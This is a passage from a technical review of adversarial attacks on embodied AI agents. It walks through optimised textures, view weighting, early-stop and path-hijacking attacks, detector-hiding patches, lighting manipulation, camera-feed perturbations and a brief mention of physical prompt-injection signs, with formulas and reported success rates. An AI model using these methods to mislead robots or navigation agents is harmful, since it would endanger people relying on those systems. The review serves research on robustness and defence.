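Random noise did little damage, so the optimised pattern causes the failures, not merely the object's unfamiliar look. A texture computed on a single frame already caused most of the harm. Textures transferred better between closely related models. Those computed for OpenVLA made its variant OpenVLA-OFT fail in 61.5 to 70.6 per cent of trials, depending on the group of tasks, but made π0.5 fail in only 27.8 to 36.5 per cent.

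The textures also worked outside the simulator. Chen, Huang and colleagues 3D-printed altered objects and tested them on a real robot arm with a single colour camera. They ran 100 trials per task and found failure rates of about 67 per cent. During optimisation they had used expectation over transformation, varying the object's pose and distance and the image's brightness, contrast and blur. An EQA agent would be harder to attack, because it crosses whole rooms and sees a sofa from a much wider range of distances and angles than a camera sees an object on a table.

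The method is not specific to robot arms, however. House3D outputs a mask for every object in view, so an attacker could render a sofa with a differentiable renderer and combine it with a room rendered in OpenGL in the same way. The attacker would still have to match the lighting of the original renderer, whose settings Liu and colleagues treated as unknown.

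## Choosing which views and objects to alter

A differentiable renderer can supply gradients for every surface in a house, but the attacker still has to decide which surfaces to change. According to Das and colleagues, the houses in EQA have about eight rooms and 54 different objects each. Most of those objects never appear in the frames the agent uses to answer. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the surfaces by working backwards from the answer.

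### From a recorded route to a list of objects

They compute the attack for one question and one route at a time, in five steps:

1. Run the agent and record its last $N$ views, which form the history $H$. PACMAN's answering module ignores everything before the last five frames, so for its answers $N$ is effectively five.
2. Give each view a score that reflects how strongly it affects the probability of the correct answer.
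3. Keep the $K$ views with the highest scores. The main experiments use $K = 3$.
4. List the objects that appear in those views. Their number is $M$, and the main experiments alter all of them.
5. Adjust each listed object to lower the probability of the correct answer, redraw the scene and repeat.

The score in step 2 adapts *Grad-CAM* (2016), a technique that uses gradients to highlight the regions of an image behind a network's output. Inside a convolutional network, an image becomes a stack of feature maps. Each map is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern responds at each place in the image. Let $Z^n_{t,i,j}$ be the response at position $(i,j)$ of map $n$ for view $t$, with $r$ maps of size $u \times v$. The score of the view is

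$$w_t = \max\left(0,\; \sum_{n=1}^{r} \frac{1}{u v} \sum_{i=1}^{u} \sum_{j=1}^{v} \frac{\partial P(y \mid H)}{\partial Z^n_{t,i,j}}\right)$$

Each derivative measures how fast the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises as that response grows. The formula averages the derivatives over each map, adds the averages and replaces a negative total with zero. *Grad-CAM* also averages the derivatives over each map, but it then uses the averages to weight the feature maps, which still show where in the image each pattern responds. This score omits the weighting and gives one number for the whole view.

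A large gradient means that the answer is sensitive to a view, but not necessarily that the view produced the answer. If one clear look at a living room has already made the agent almost certain of its answer, small changes to that view may barely change the answer's probability, so the view will have a low score. Positive and negative derivatives within a view can also cancel out.

Liu and colleagues then normalise the scores:

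$$\bar{w}_t = \frac{w_t - \mu}{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the scores and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the attacker's budget. Normalising keeps the views in the same order but gives every below-average view a negative weight.

Let $\phi_m$ be the property under attack, such as the texture of object $x_m$, and let $\Phi(S_k)$ be the set of objects visible in the kept view $S_k$. The change to the object is

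$$\Delta\phi_m = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big(x_m \in \Phi(S_k)\big)\; \bar{w}_k\; \nabla_{\phi_m} \mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the object appears in the view and 0 otherwise. The gradient has no view index, so the sum equals a single gradient multiplied by the total weight of the kept views that contain the object. An object in two important views is therefore altered by a larger step than an object in one.

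The sign needs care. Liu and colleagues write that they add $\Delta\phi_m$ to the object, but their loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the probability of the correct answer. Adding a positive multiple of its gradient would raise that probability and help the agent. The attacker has to subtract:

$$\phi_m \leftarrow \phi_m - \eta\, \Delta\phi_m$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is probably a slip in the notation only. Their optimiser is stochastic gradient descent, which subtracts gradients by default, and the agents' accuracy did fall. It runs with a momentum of 0.9, so each step also carries over most of the previous one. The full objective adds the penalty on visible change described in the previous section.

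### Five views and three objects

Suppose an agent is answering "What room is the chessboard located in?" As it turns towards the chessboard, its last five views contain a sofa, a laptop and finally the chessboard.

| View | Total gradient | Score $w_t$ | Normalised $\bar{w}_t$ | Objects in view | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 | −5 | sofa | no |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | sofa | yes |
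| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −2 | sofa | no |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 | sofa, laptop | yes |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | laptop, chessboard | yes |

The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, so view 4, for example, gets a weight of $(0.9 - 0.5)/0.1 = 4$. With $K = 3$, the attacker keeps views 2, 4 and 5. The sofa appears in views 2 and 4, so its total weight is $1 + 4 = 5$. The laptop appears in views 4 and 5 and has a total of $4 + 2 = 6$, while the chessboard has a total of 2.

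Now take one colour value from each object's texture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a step size of 0.5.

| Object | Total weight | Gradient of $P$ | Weight × gradient | Change to the colour value | Effect on $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 5 | +0.020 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.0010 |
| Laptop | 6 | −0.010 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.0003 |
| Chessboard | 2 | +0.030 | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.0009 |

Together the three changes lower the probability of "living room" by about 0.0022. If the update used the sign as printed, they would raise it by the same amount. The chessboard has the steepest gradient, but the sofa changes more because it appears in more heavily weighted views. The real attack does this in every round for every colour value of every listed object.

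The normalisation always makes the five weights add up to zero. If the attacker kept all five views in this example, the sofa's total weight would be $-5 + 1 - 2 + 4 = -2$, and its texture would move in the direction that helps the agent. An object visible in all five views would not change. Liu and colleagues ran their attack with $K = 5$ and describe no such problem, so their program presumably handles the weights differently from the printed formula.

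### Accuracy under attack

PACMAN answered almost no questions correctly under the attack. The table shows the accuracy of PACMAN and three related agents in unaltered and altered houses. Liu and colleagues computed every alteration on PACMAN, so the other three rows show how well the attack transfers to other agents.

| Agent | 10 actions away | 30 actions away | 50 actions away |
|---|---|---|---|
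| PACMAN | 50.23% → 6.17% | 44.19% → 4.26% | 39.94% → 3.42% |
| NAV-GRU, with a different recurrent unit for navigation | 48.97% → 8.41% | 43.72% → 6.23% | 38.26% → 5.15% |
| NAV-Reactive, without memory for navigation | 48.19% → 8.26% | 43.73% → 5.25% | 37.62% → 5.39% |
| VIS-VGG, with a different image encoder | 50.16% → 6.33% | 45.81% → 4.84% | 37.84% → 4.29% |

Under the two older attacks, *MeshAdv* and the method of Zeng and colleagues, PACMAN's accuracy was between 13.11 and 17.15 per cent across the three distances. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) reports that always giving the most common answer achieves 17.15 per cent on this dataset, so the agent did about as well under the older attacks as it would have by using that strategy. It did much worse under the newer attack, which is possible because the optimisation pushes the agent away from the correct answer to each particular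 question.

The wrong answers were often the same type as the correct ones. Asked what was next to the fruit bowl in the living room, the agent answered "television" instead of "chair" after the attack altered the table, the chairs and the bowl. It placed a sink in the kitchen instead of the bathroom, and a cup in a bedroom instead of the living room. It also called a white mirror black. The limit of 32 levels per pixel matters here because without it an attacker could paint the mirror black, which would make the agent's answer correct.

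The losses in transfer were small, at most 2.24 percentage points. But Liu and colleagues describe NAV-GRU and NAV-Reactive as differing from PACMAN only in how they navigate. If their answering modules are the same as PACMAN's, these two results mainly show that the altered objects still come into view when a different navigator steers the agent. VIS-VGG is a more demanding test because it processes the images with a different network, yet the attack transferred to it best.

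Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents rely on similar evidence. For 32 questions, they compared the three most important views for PACMAN with those for VIS-VGG and found that 83.33 per cent were the same. Two random choices of three views out of five would share 60 per cent of them on average, so the agents do seem to favour the same views, but much of the agreement would arise by chance. The agents also learned from the same dataset, which by itself would encourage them to rely on similar cues.

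### Recognising an object while moving

The same method works on a task without questions. In *Embodied Visual Recognition*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2019) placed an agent three to six metres from a partly hidden object and marked the visible part with a box in the first frame. The agent has to name the object and estimate its full outline, and it can move to get a better view. Their model, Embodied Mask R-CNN, extends an object detector with a recurrent network that combines the features of all frames so far. A separate network chooses the movements.

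Liu and colleagues used access to this model's internals to attack it, reducing its recognition accuracy from 89.91 to 18.32 per cent. Movement usually helps this agent because new viewpoints reveal hidden parts of the object, but in an altered room they also reveal more altered surfaces.

It is hard to say how close 18.32 per cent is to guessing. The original task had eight categories, including bed, chair and sofa. Liu and colleagues used the EQA-v1 houses instead, and their examples include a cabinet and a stereo set, which are not among the eight.

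In two of their three examples, the agent failed to recognise an object that the attack had not altered. It failed to recognise a stereo set after the attack altered a dog, a book, a desk, a vase and a carpet, and a bed after changes to a sofa, a cabinet, a stereo set, a heater and a carpet. A network that combines information across an image can evidently misjudge an object because of what surrounds it.

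### How many views and objects the attack needs

Liu and colleagues varied the number of views, $K$, from one to five in the 30-action setting. Three views brought the attack on navigation nearly to full strength, and extra views helped less when the aim was a wrong answer. They attribute this to the overlap between neighbouring views, which mostly show the same objects. PACMAN covers only a short distance in five frames, so a fourth view adds little if the sofa and the laptop are already among the objects to alter.

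They then fixed the number of views, $K$, at three and varied the number of altered objects, $M$, from one to six. The attack became much stronger as they altered more objects, up to about five. It levelled off there because three views rarely contain more than five or six objects. The limit reflects how much the agent can see and is little evidence of how many altered objects it could withstand. In a more cluttered room, or with a wider field of view, the attack might continue to strengthen.

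The test of $M$ does not show that context matters more than the area changed. Liu and colleagues describe the perturbation as distributed over several objects, but they kept the limit at 32 levels throughout, and that limit applies to each pixel separately. Altering a second object therefore does not force the attacker to alter the first one less, and an attack on five objects changes more of the image. A fairer test would compare several small objects with one large object that covers the same number of pixels.

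These results also help explain the method's advantage over the older attacks. Its most distinctive feature is choosing views by their gradients, yet the number of views had little effect on answering, while the number of objects had a large effect. Much of the gain may therefore come from altering everything near the end of the route. Neither test compares the three highest-scoring views with three random ones, which would be necessary to measure how much the scores contribute.

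Chen and colleagues compared ways of weighting frames in attacks on robot arms, a related task. When they gave the frames of each manipulation sequence random weights, the robot failed in 73.7 per cent of trials, over eight points fewer than with equal weights. Their own weights raised the failure rate six points above that of equal weights. An attacker who cannot reliably estimate the importance of views may therefore do better to weight them equally. Weighting probably matters less for PACMAN's answers, because its last five frames resemble one another, whereas an arm's task has one unusually critical moment, the grasp.

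An attacker who places a written sign must also choose where to put it. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a search for locations where the sign is likely to attract the model's attention without looking implausible or too conspicuous.

### Context matters more for some questions

The benefit of altering several objects depended on the type of question. Liu and colleagues compared attacks on one object with attacks on the wider context, separately for colour questions and for questions about an object's room or neighbours, which they call location and composition questions.

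| Question type | Accuracy with one object altered | Accuracy with context altered |
|---|---|---|
| Location and composition | 28.51% | 4.67% |
| Colour | 9.88% | 3.56% |

These figures only make sense as the accuracy that remained after the attack, although Liu and colleagues call them attack success rates. They say that altering the context is far more effective for location and composition questions, yet the contextual attack has the lower figure. A success rate below 5 per cent would also contradict their main result. The two figures for the contextual attack lie on either side of the overall figure of 4.26 per cent in the same setting, as they should if they measure remaining accuracy.

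For colour questions, altering one object produced most of the attack's effect. A mirror's colour is visible on the mirror itself, and the rest of the room gives little information about it. For "What room is the sink located in?", the answer depends on the surroundings, so if the attacker alters only the sink, the bathtub and tiles still suggest a bathroom. Attention maps, which highlight the parts of each view that most affected the answer, are consistent with this explanation. They spread over surrounding objects for location and composition questions and concentrated on the named object for colour questions.

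Composition questions need a separate explanation from location questions, because grouping the two may overstate the role of background clues. In the fruit bowl example, the chair was the correct answer as well as a background clue, so an attacker who changes only the bowl leaves the answer unchanged.

The results also do not show that an attacker can leave the object named in the question alone. Liu and colleagues call everything they alter in the chosen views "contextual objects", and this often includes the named object. They altered the sink and its tap for the question about the sink, and the chessboard, the cup and the sofa for the question about the cup. Their chessboard example is an exception, since they altered only the sofa and the laptop. The test by question type therefore compares altering one object with altering several, and it does not isolate the effect of altering objects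 that the question leaves out.

Research on question answering about single images offers some evidence on that point. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) tested models that explain their answers in words. The attack removed objects that did not answer the question but influenced the explanation. The explanations became less consistent, and on one dataset a score for their level of detail fell from 1.97 to 1.77. This modest effect supports the general idea but is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in EQA.

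### New questions and new starting points

An attacker who alters a real room would rarely know exactly what the user will ask or where the agent will start. Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of uncertainty by altering a scene for one question and one route, saving it, and then changing either the question or the starting point.

| Test | 10 actions away | 30 actions away | 50 actions away |
|---|---|---|---|
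| Unaltered scene | 51.42% | 42.68% | 39.15% |
| Altered scene, original question and start | 6.05% | 3.98% | 3.52% |
| Altered scene, new question about the same object | 10.17% | 8.13% | 7.98% |
| Altered scene, new starting point | 8.19% | 7.26% | 7.14% |

The attack weakened only a little when the questions or starting points were new, with new questions weakening it slightly more. Accuracy still stayed far below its level in unaltered scenes.

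The new questions were fairly close to the old ones. For example, an attack computed for "What is the color of the table in the living-room?" was tested on "What is next to the table in the living-room?" Both questions lead the agent to the same table, where it sees much the same altered furniture. The result does not extend to a question about the bed upstairs, because the agent might never see an altered object while answering it. The test also did not change the question and the starting point together.

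The attack also transfers to new starting points, probably because a successful route ends near the same object wherever the agent begins, and PACMAN answers from its last five frames. The optimisation had also covered each object from five directions. However, some of the errors may come from the agent getting lost, since the new starting points were in random rooms and locations, and a lost agent will often answer wrongly even in an unaltered house. The attack's exact effect can't be measured without figures for the unaltered scene with the new starts and the new questions, which the table doesn't include. Still, a change of start alone is unlikely to bring accuracy down to 7 per cent.

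In related work on agents that navigate by written instructions, *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) optimised the appearance of one added object. The object could make agents stop early or follow a route the attacker chose, even with instructions and paths not used in the optimisation.

Making one texture work across many unrelated scenes is harder. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, studied models that recognise actions in videos or predict the next action, but do not control the camera. They optimised a single printable texture over hundreds of clips, each with a different camera path relative to the object. The gradients from different clips often conflicted, because a change that harmed the model's prediction in one clip could help it in another.

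Their method deals with this in two stages. It first pulls the model's internal representations of the attacked clips towards one another and away from those of the clean clips, so that a single texture can push them all in a similar direction. It then lowers the probability of the correct label, with more weight on clips that show less of the texture. Liu and colleagues do nearly the opposite, giving more weight to the views that already affect the answer most. This suits an attack on one known route. When the route is unknown, there is a case for giving more weight to the views that show less of the texture, because the agent may get no better ones.

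On new kitchen videos, the attack by Xia and colleagues turned an average of 41.1 per cent of three models' initially correct predictions into errors. Ordinary expectation over transformation, given the same camera paths, reached 35.7 per cent, and a plain black texture reached 4.4 per cent. Assuming that PACMAN would have been as accurate in the unaltered scene from new starting points as from the original ones, the attack on it turned at least 83 per cent of correct answers from the new points into errors in the 30-action setting. But that attack could alter several objects and compute new textures for each question, whereas the attack on the video models used one small texture that had to work in every clip.

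## Making the agent stop early or miss its target

An attacker can also disrupt the agent's navigation so that it never gathers the evidence it needs to answer. Altered surfaces can trigger the stop action, lead the agent along a path the attacker chose, or keep its object detector from finding the target. A lighting change can disturb every view at once. Only the stop attack has results from EQA, again from Liu and colleagues. The other evidence comes from agents that follow written directions, search for a named object or walk to a given point. These agents have the same camera, movements and stop action as EQA agents, but they do not have to answer a question.

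### Triggering the stop action

Liu and colleagues attack navigation by optimising textures so that PACMAN predicts "stop" while it is still searching. The general loss in their paper lowers the probability of the correct action, which on its own could just as easily cause a wrong turn. A reliable stop attack therefore has to raise the probability of "stop" itself. The table shows PACMAN's average distances in metres before and after the attack.

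| Start | $d_T$ (distance at the end) | $d_\Delta$ (progress) | $d_{min}$ (closest point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions away | 1.05 → 1.06 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.26 → 0.90 |
| 30 actions away | 2.43 → 3.19 | 0.45 → −0.39 | 0.97 → 2.47 |
| 50 actions away | 3.82 → 5.58 | 1.86 → 0.10 | 1.99 → 5.33 |

In the 50-action setting, the agent starts an average of 5.68 metres from its target, calculated by adding its final distance to its progress. Without the attack, it gets 1.86 metres closer, about a third of the way, and ends 3.82 metres from the target. With the attack, it gets 0.10 metres closer, less than half a forward step, and ends 5.58 metres away. At its closest point, the attacked agent is only 0.35 metres nearer to the target than when it started.

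In the 10-action setting, the attack keeps the agent from getting as close to the target but barely changes its final distance. The agent starts only 1.15 metres from the target. Without an attack, it walks to within 0.26 metres and then away again, ending 1.05 metres away, so an agent that stopped at once would end up almost equally far from the target. Under attack, the agent's closest point is 0.90 metres from the target on average.

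In the 30-action setting, the agent ended farther away than it began. Stopping immediately would give a progress of zero, so the agent must sometimes have walked in the wrong direction. One of the two attacked values is probably slightly off, because they add up to 2.80 metres, while the study's other results for this setting all add up to 2.88. Average distances also cannot show how often the agent chose "stop", because an agent that wanders around far from the target can produce the same figures as one that stands still.

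The attack transferred well to the three related agents over long distances. In the 50-action setting, they ended 5.42 to 5.70 metres from the target, compared with 3.67 to 4.17 metres in unaltered houses. In the 30-action setting, their final distance grew by only 0.10 to 0.49 metres, compared with 0.76 for PACMAN. The two older attacks, which were designed to make a network mislabel an object, hardly affected the route. Under *MeshAdv*, PACMAN's final distance in the 50-action setting rose from 3.82 to 3.90 metres, although its accuracy fell by two thirds. Liu and colleagues computed separate textures for navigation and for answering, so the stop attack did not cause the low accuracies in the previous section.

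Newer agents have no single "stop" output of this kind. In *CommCP* (2026), a system in which several robots answer questions together, the vision-language model assigns a probability to each of four answers. It also gives a relevance score, which is its probability of saying "yes" when asked whether it is confident about answering from the current view. The robot stops working on a question when exactly one answer $L$ satisfies

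$$\mathrm{Ans}(L) \times \mathrm{Rel} > 1 - \epsilon_2$$

where $\epsilon_2$ is set by the user. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the model, still in the hallway, gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.9 and the view a relevance of 0.3. The product is 0.27, and the search continues. If an altered picture on the wall raises the relevance to 0.95, the product becomes 0.855 and the search ends. The attacker has not changed the model's preferred answer, only how soon the model settles on it.

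Current models often stop too soon even without an attacker. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested five frontier models on physical search and inspection tasks. The best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 23.2 per cent of episodes, and most failures came from ending exploration too early. However, stopping slightly earlier can reduce accuracy only modestly. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), Claude Haiku's median stopping point fell from step 13 to step 9 when it ran with less reasoning effort, and its accuracy fell by 5.0 points. An agent can also sometimes answer correctly despite a failed route. Garg and colleagues found that the agent answered 45.5 per cent of questions without reaching any target, having travelled only 1.03 metres on average.

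Attacks can also freeze robots controlled by vision-language-action models. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes a white-box attack that alters the camera image so that the model outputs a token for inaction, even when given instructions that the attacker did not use in the optimisation. Controlling these robots is related to embodied question answering but is a different task, and the attacker changes the image rather than the room.

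### Steering the agent along a chosen path

In the hijacking attack by Yang and colleagues, the attacker decides where the agent should go. Their target, HAMT, follows written directions through scans of real houses. It moves between fixed viewpoints, receives a full panorama at each, and keeps a record of what it has observed. The attack recolours one object that is already in the house, in four steps:

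1. Choose an object that fills at least 40 per cent of one of the 36 images in a viewpoint's panorama. At least five known routes must pass through that viewpoint.
2. Choose a destination at least three metres from the goal in the instructions, and find the shortest path to it from the object.
3. Draw the object with a differentiable renderer, as it appears from that viewpoint and the next two on the path.
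4. Adjust the texture until the agent assigns a high probability to every action on the attacker's path.

In simplified notation, the loss for one set of instructions is

$$\ell = -\sum_{t} \ln \pi_\theta(\hat{a}_t \mid I, h_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's probability for an action, $\hat{a}_t$ is the action the attacker wants at step $t$, $I$ is the instruction and $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A wanted action with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so the optimisation focuses on the steps where the agent is still unlikely to take the wanted action. Averaging the loss over many instructions and earlier routes makes the texture less dependent on any one of them. If the attacker's path is empty, the only wanted action is "stop", so the same method becomes a stop attack.

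The table shows the results for two sets of instructions, R2R and the longer RxR. The attacks were tested on new instructions and new routes to the object, but in the same houses used to develop them. The stop attack and the steering attack used separate textures.

| Outcome | R2R, unaltered | R2R, altered | RxR, unaltered | RxR, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the object (stop attack) | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
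| Ends at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Reaches that destination at any point | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Ends at the instructed goal (steering attack) | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

Steering the agent to a chosen destination is harder than making it stop early because the agent must make several wrong decisions in a row, some of them after the object has left its view. If the attack succeeded at each decision 70 per cent of the time, it would succeed at four in a row only 24 per cent of the time. On R2R, the attack reduced success at the instructed goal by 28.57 percentage points but increased arrivals at the attacker's destination by only 17.95, so it disrupted more journeys than it redirected.

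On RxR, many agents reached the attacker's destination and then kept walking. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the long routes HAMT was trained on. The route to the object and the attacker's path together averaged two to three steps fewer than an ordinary RxR route, so the agent had to stop earlier than it was used to. They give the same explanation for why the stop attack was weak on RxR, where the agent had to stop between steps 4 and 6 on average, while ordinary routes average about 10.5 steps.

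In further tests of steering on R2R, the agent ended at the attacker's destination in 19.05 per cent of trials when the optimisation covered three viewpoints, but in 4.08 per cent when it covered only the first. Larger objects worked better, and sofas and tables were especially effective. Mentioning the altered object in the instructions made no significant difference. This is consistent with the use of contextual objects to attack EQA agents, although Yang and colleagues suggest that HAMT may simply connect words and objects poorly.

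Several conditions favoured the attacker. The experimenters led the agent to the object before letting it move freely, so the figures exclude journeys on which it would never have passed the object. They allowed each colour value of the texture to change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 levels out of 255, compared with the 32 levels Liu and colleagues allowed in the rendered image. HAMT also ends its journey with a single "stop" decision at one viewpoint, whereas PACMAN takes small steps and makes many more decisions on the way. However, an EQA agent might be easier to divert because it has no written directions to contradict the altered object.

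The method has been tested only in simulation. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes adversarial objects that draw a robot arm's gripper towards them. The objects worked on models with image encoders other than the one used to optimise them, and the study also tested them on a real arm. However, a robot arm's camera views the workspace from close by, so the study is stronger evidence that physical adversarial objects can work than that they would work on an agent moving through a building.

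### Hiding the target from the detector

Many agents that search for objects use a separate detector to label what the camera records. If the detector misses the target, the agent may walk past it and keep searching. Chen and colleagues attacked such a detector, Mask R-CNN, by attaching patches to the target object. They needed access to the detector's internals but not to the route planner's.

They begin by choosing useful viewpoints. Virtual cameras stand in circles of different radii around the object and face its centre $(c_x, c_y, c_z)$. Camera $i$ of $N$ on a circle of radius $r$ has the position

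$$\mathbf{p}_i(r) = \left(c_x + r\cos\frac{2\pi i}{N},\; c_y,\; c_z + r\sin\frac{2\pi i}{N}\right)$$

The method keeps only the views in which the detector finds the unaltered object with enough confidence. If the detector already misses a television from a steep angle, the attacker gains nothing by targeting that view.

The method then optimises the patch's colours over all the remaining views. It renders each view with Mitsuba 3, a differentiable renderer, and changes the colours in the direction that increases the detector's error. The object's label has a weight of 0.7 in that error, and three terms for finding and outlining the object have a weight of 0.1 each, so the attack works mostly by making the detector misclassify the object.

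The second stage keeps the colours fixed and adjusts the patch's opacity at each point, starting from 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues separate the stages because the gradients for colour and opacity can conflict early on and leave a conspicuous patch. They report that the detector missed a television in 74.38 per cent of views after they optimised the patch on one view, 89.26 per cent after 20 views, and 98.35 per cent once they had also optimised the opacity. They describe a test on 100 new views, but these percentages match whole numbers of views out of 121, so the test may have included some of the views used to compute the patch.

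The effect on the search itself was smaller. Averaged over six kinds of object, success fell from 94.85 to 72.46 per cent, and SPL, given here as a percentage, from 51.87 to 30.99. Agents that still found the target thus often took longer routes. The results differed widely between objects:

- For the television, success fell from 100 to 60 per cent.
- For the bed, it stayed at 94.11 per cent, although the routes became less efficient.
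- For the plant, it fell from 93.75 to 62.50 per cent. A texture covering the whole object, in the style of Liu and colleagues, reduced it further, to 37.50 per cent.

These averages come from little data. Chen and colleagues used one scene for each kind of object and placed the patch by hand, so a different room or position could change the result considerably. They also report 100 episodes per object, but a rate of 93.75 per cent cannot come from 100 episodes. It fits 15 successes in 16, and if there were only 16 episodes, five more failures would account for the whole drop for the plant.

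The patch was also easier to see during the search than during the optimisation, because the simulator, Habitat, does not support transparent materials. The study therefore does not show that the nearly invisible version would mislead a moving agent. Chen and colleagues propose printing the patch on transparent film but did not test a printed one.

For EQA, the result matters most for agents like HFLEX-EQA, which build a map from detected objects. If the detector never labeled a chessboard, the chessboard would be missing from the map, and the agent might keep exploring until its budget ran out. The agent could still answer correctly if one of its stored pictures showed the chessboard, since the vision-language model processes those pictures without using the detector.

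### Changing the light

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attacks two navigation agents, SPOC and FLaRe, in simulated homes. The agents have to find an object, fetch one or visit every room. The attacker controls a single light for the whole home. This requires no printed pattern, and a black-box attacker can test the light's effect by watching where the agent goes.

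The attack first looks for a harmful constant brightness. From the current level, it tries one slightly brighter and one slightly darker, runs the whole episode under each, and usually moves towards the level with the larger loss:

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T}\, \lVert p_t - G \rVert$$

Here $p_t$ is the agent's position at step $t$, $G$ is the target's position and $T$ is the length of the episode. The factor $t/T$ gives more weight to later steps, because an agent can often correct an early detour. The search ends as soon as the agent fails.

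A second stage switches the light on and off during the episode. At every step, the attacker works out what the agent would do with the light on and with it off, and flips the switch if that would turn the agent further from its target. This requires the agent's position and heading, the target's position, and a way to test the agent's response to both images before it moves. An attacker has all of these in a simulator, but not at a real light switch.

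The table shows the share of initially successful episodes that failed under each kind of change. The wall textures come from a comparison attack, which also searches by trial and error.

| Agent and task | Random brightness | Wall textures | Searched brightness | Searched brightness and switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23.23% | 54.90% | 60.38% | 96.23% |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75.00% | 87.50% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
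| SPOC, visit every room | 23.75% | 50.62% | 52.44% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12.20% | 37.57% | 47.27% | 52.73% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17.27% | 53.98% | 68.81% | 93.58% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15.08% | 45.53% | 57.48% | 74.80% |

The figures for attacks that search for a harmful brightness level probably overstate what someone could do with a dimmer. In a preliminary test of SPOC's object search, Li and colleagues varied the brightness from 0 to 2 over 200 episodes, and the success rate differed by less than ten percentage points between the best and worst levels. No single level was very harmful, so the attack's strength comes from choosing a level separately for each episode after several attempts.

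Some of those failures may be due to chance. An agent that fails one time in ten for reasons unrelated to the attack will fail at least once in ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time, and the search counts the first failure as a success for the attacker. The random-brightness test gave the attacker only one attempt. The percentages for SPOC's object search cannot all be based on the same number of initially successful episodes, which suggests that its results varied between runs even in normal light.

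Switching the light added little unless it happened often. With one or two switches per episode, 63.21 per cent of SPOC's object searches failed, compared with 60.38 per cent under constant light. The failure rate reached 96.23 per cent only with unlimited switching. The same number of switches at random moments caused 85.85 per cent of searches to fail, so most of the increase came from the flicker itself, which a resident would probably notice.

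Poor light can also impair agents when there is no attacker. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven navigation agents with simulated camera faults. Low light combined with sensor noise lowered the success rates of two agents that use only colour images by about 29 and 31 percentage points. The success rate of VLFM, which builds its map from depth measurements, changed by at most a couple of points. PACMAN has only a colour camera. HFLEX-EQA also measures depth, which could help it keep to its route in the dark but would not help it tell whether a sofa is black or navy.

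Better image encoders only partly protect an agent against changes in lighting. *LCLA* (2026) compares three encoders in a navigation agent under four altered light levels in one room. Success ranged from 53.8 to 63.9 per cent with CLIP, from 64.6 to 75.0 per cent with SigLIP and from 70.9 to 84.8 per cent with SigLIP2. The newer encoders did better at every light level, but the gap between each encoder's best and worst results did not shrink.

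The lighting attack has no direct counterpart in EQA, but Zeng and colleagues' lighting attack on single-image question answering suggests that lighting could harm an agent's answer as well as its route.

### Altering the camera image

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image, whatever the camera is pointing at. Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Attack*, used such patterns against agents that walk to a given point. If $\delta$ is the pattern, the agent receives $s + \delta$ instead of the view $s$. The pattern changes the route, and the new route changes the later views, so a pattern computed on ordinary routes may not suit the ones that follow. Ying and colleagues therefore run the agent with the current pattern, record its new routes and update the pattern on those. The gradient of the agent's expected reward $J$ is proportional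 to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_\delta(s,a)\; \nabla_\delta \log \pi(a \mid s + \delta)\,\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of action $a$ and $Q_\delta$ is the reward the agent can expect after taking it. Moving against this gradient makes the actions that lead to the goal less likely. One version of the attack only needs to know whether each recorded journey reached its goal.

In scans of real houses from the Matterport3D dataset, the attacks cut the success rate from 51 per cent to at most 2 per cent for an agent with a colour camera, and from 80 per cent to at most 4 per cent for one with a depth camera. Even an ordinary universal perturbation, which ignores the changing route, had this effect, so accounting for the route was not always necessary. It mattered more for the depth agent in Gibson, another set of scans, where success fell from 92 per cent to 44 per cent under the ordinary perturbation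 and to between 5 and 9 per cent under those that accounted for the route.

The pattern has to stay in the same place in every image, so putting it on a sofa would not work. The attacker must break into the camera feed or, as Ying and colleagues suggest, put a sticker on the sensor. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical because attackers rarely control the agent's camera. Anyone with access to the feed could also use this attack on an EQA agent, but the results are little evidence of how dangerous an altered room would be.

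*AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it still needs access to the camera feed. It adds a smooth pattern that resembles haze or dust on the lens, and computes a new one for each set of instructions. The search runs for up to 20 rounds of ten candidates, combining and varying the most harmful patterns based on the agent's action probabilities and final position. The table shows the share of initially successful journeys that failed under attack for HAMT and for MapGPT, an agent that uses a vision-language model to make its decisions.

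| Change to every image | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch over part of the view | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Random noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
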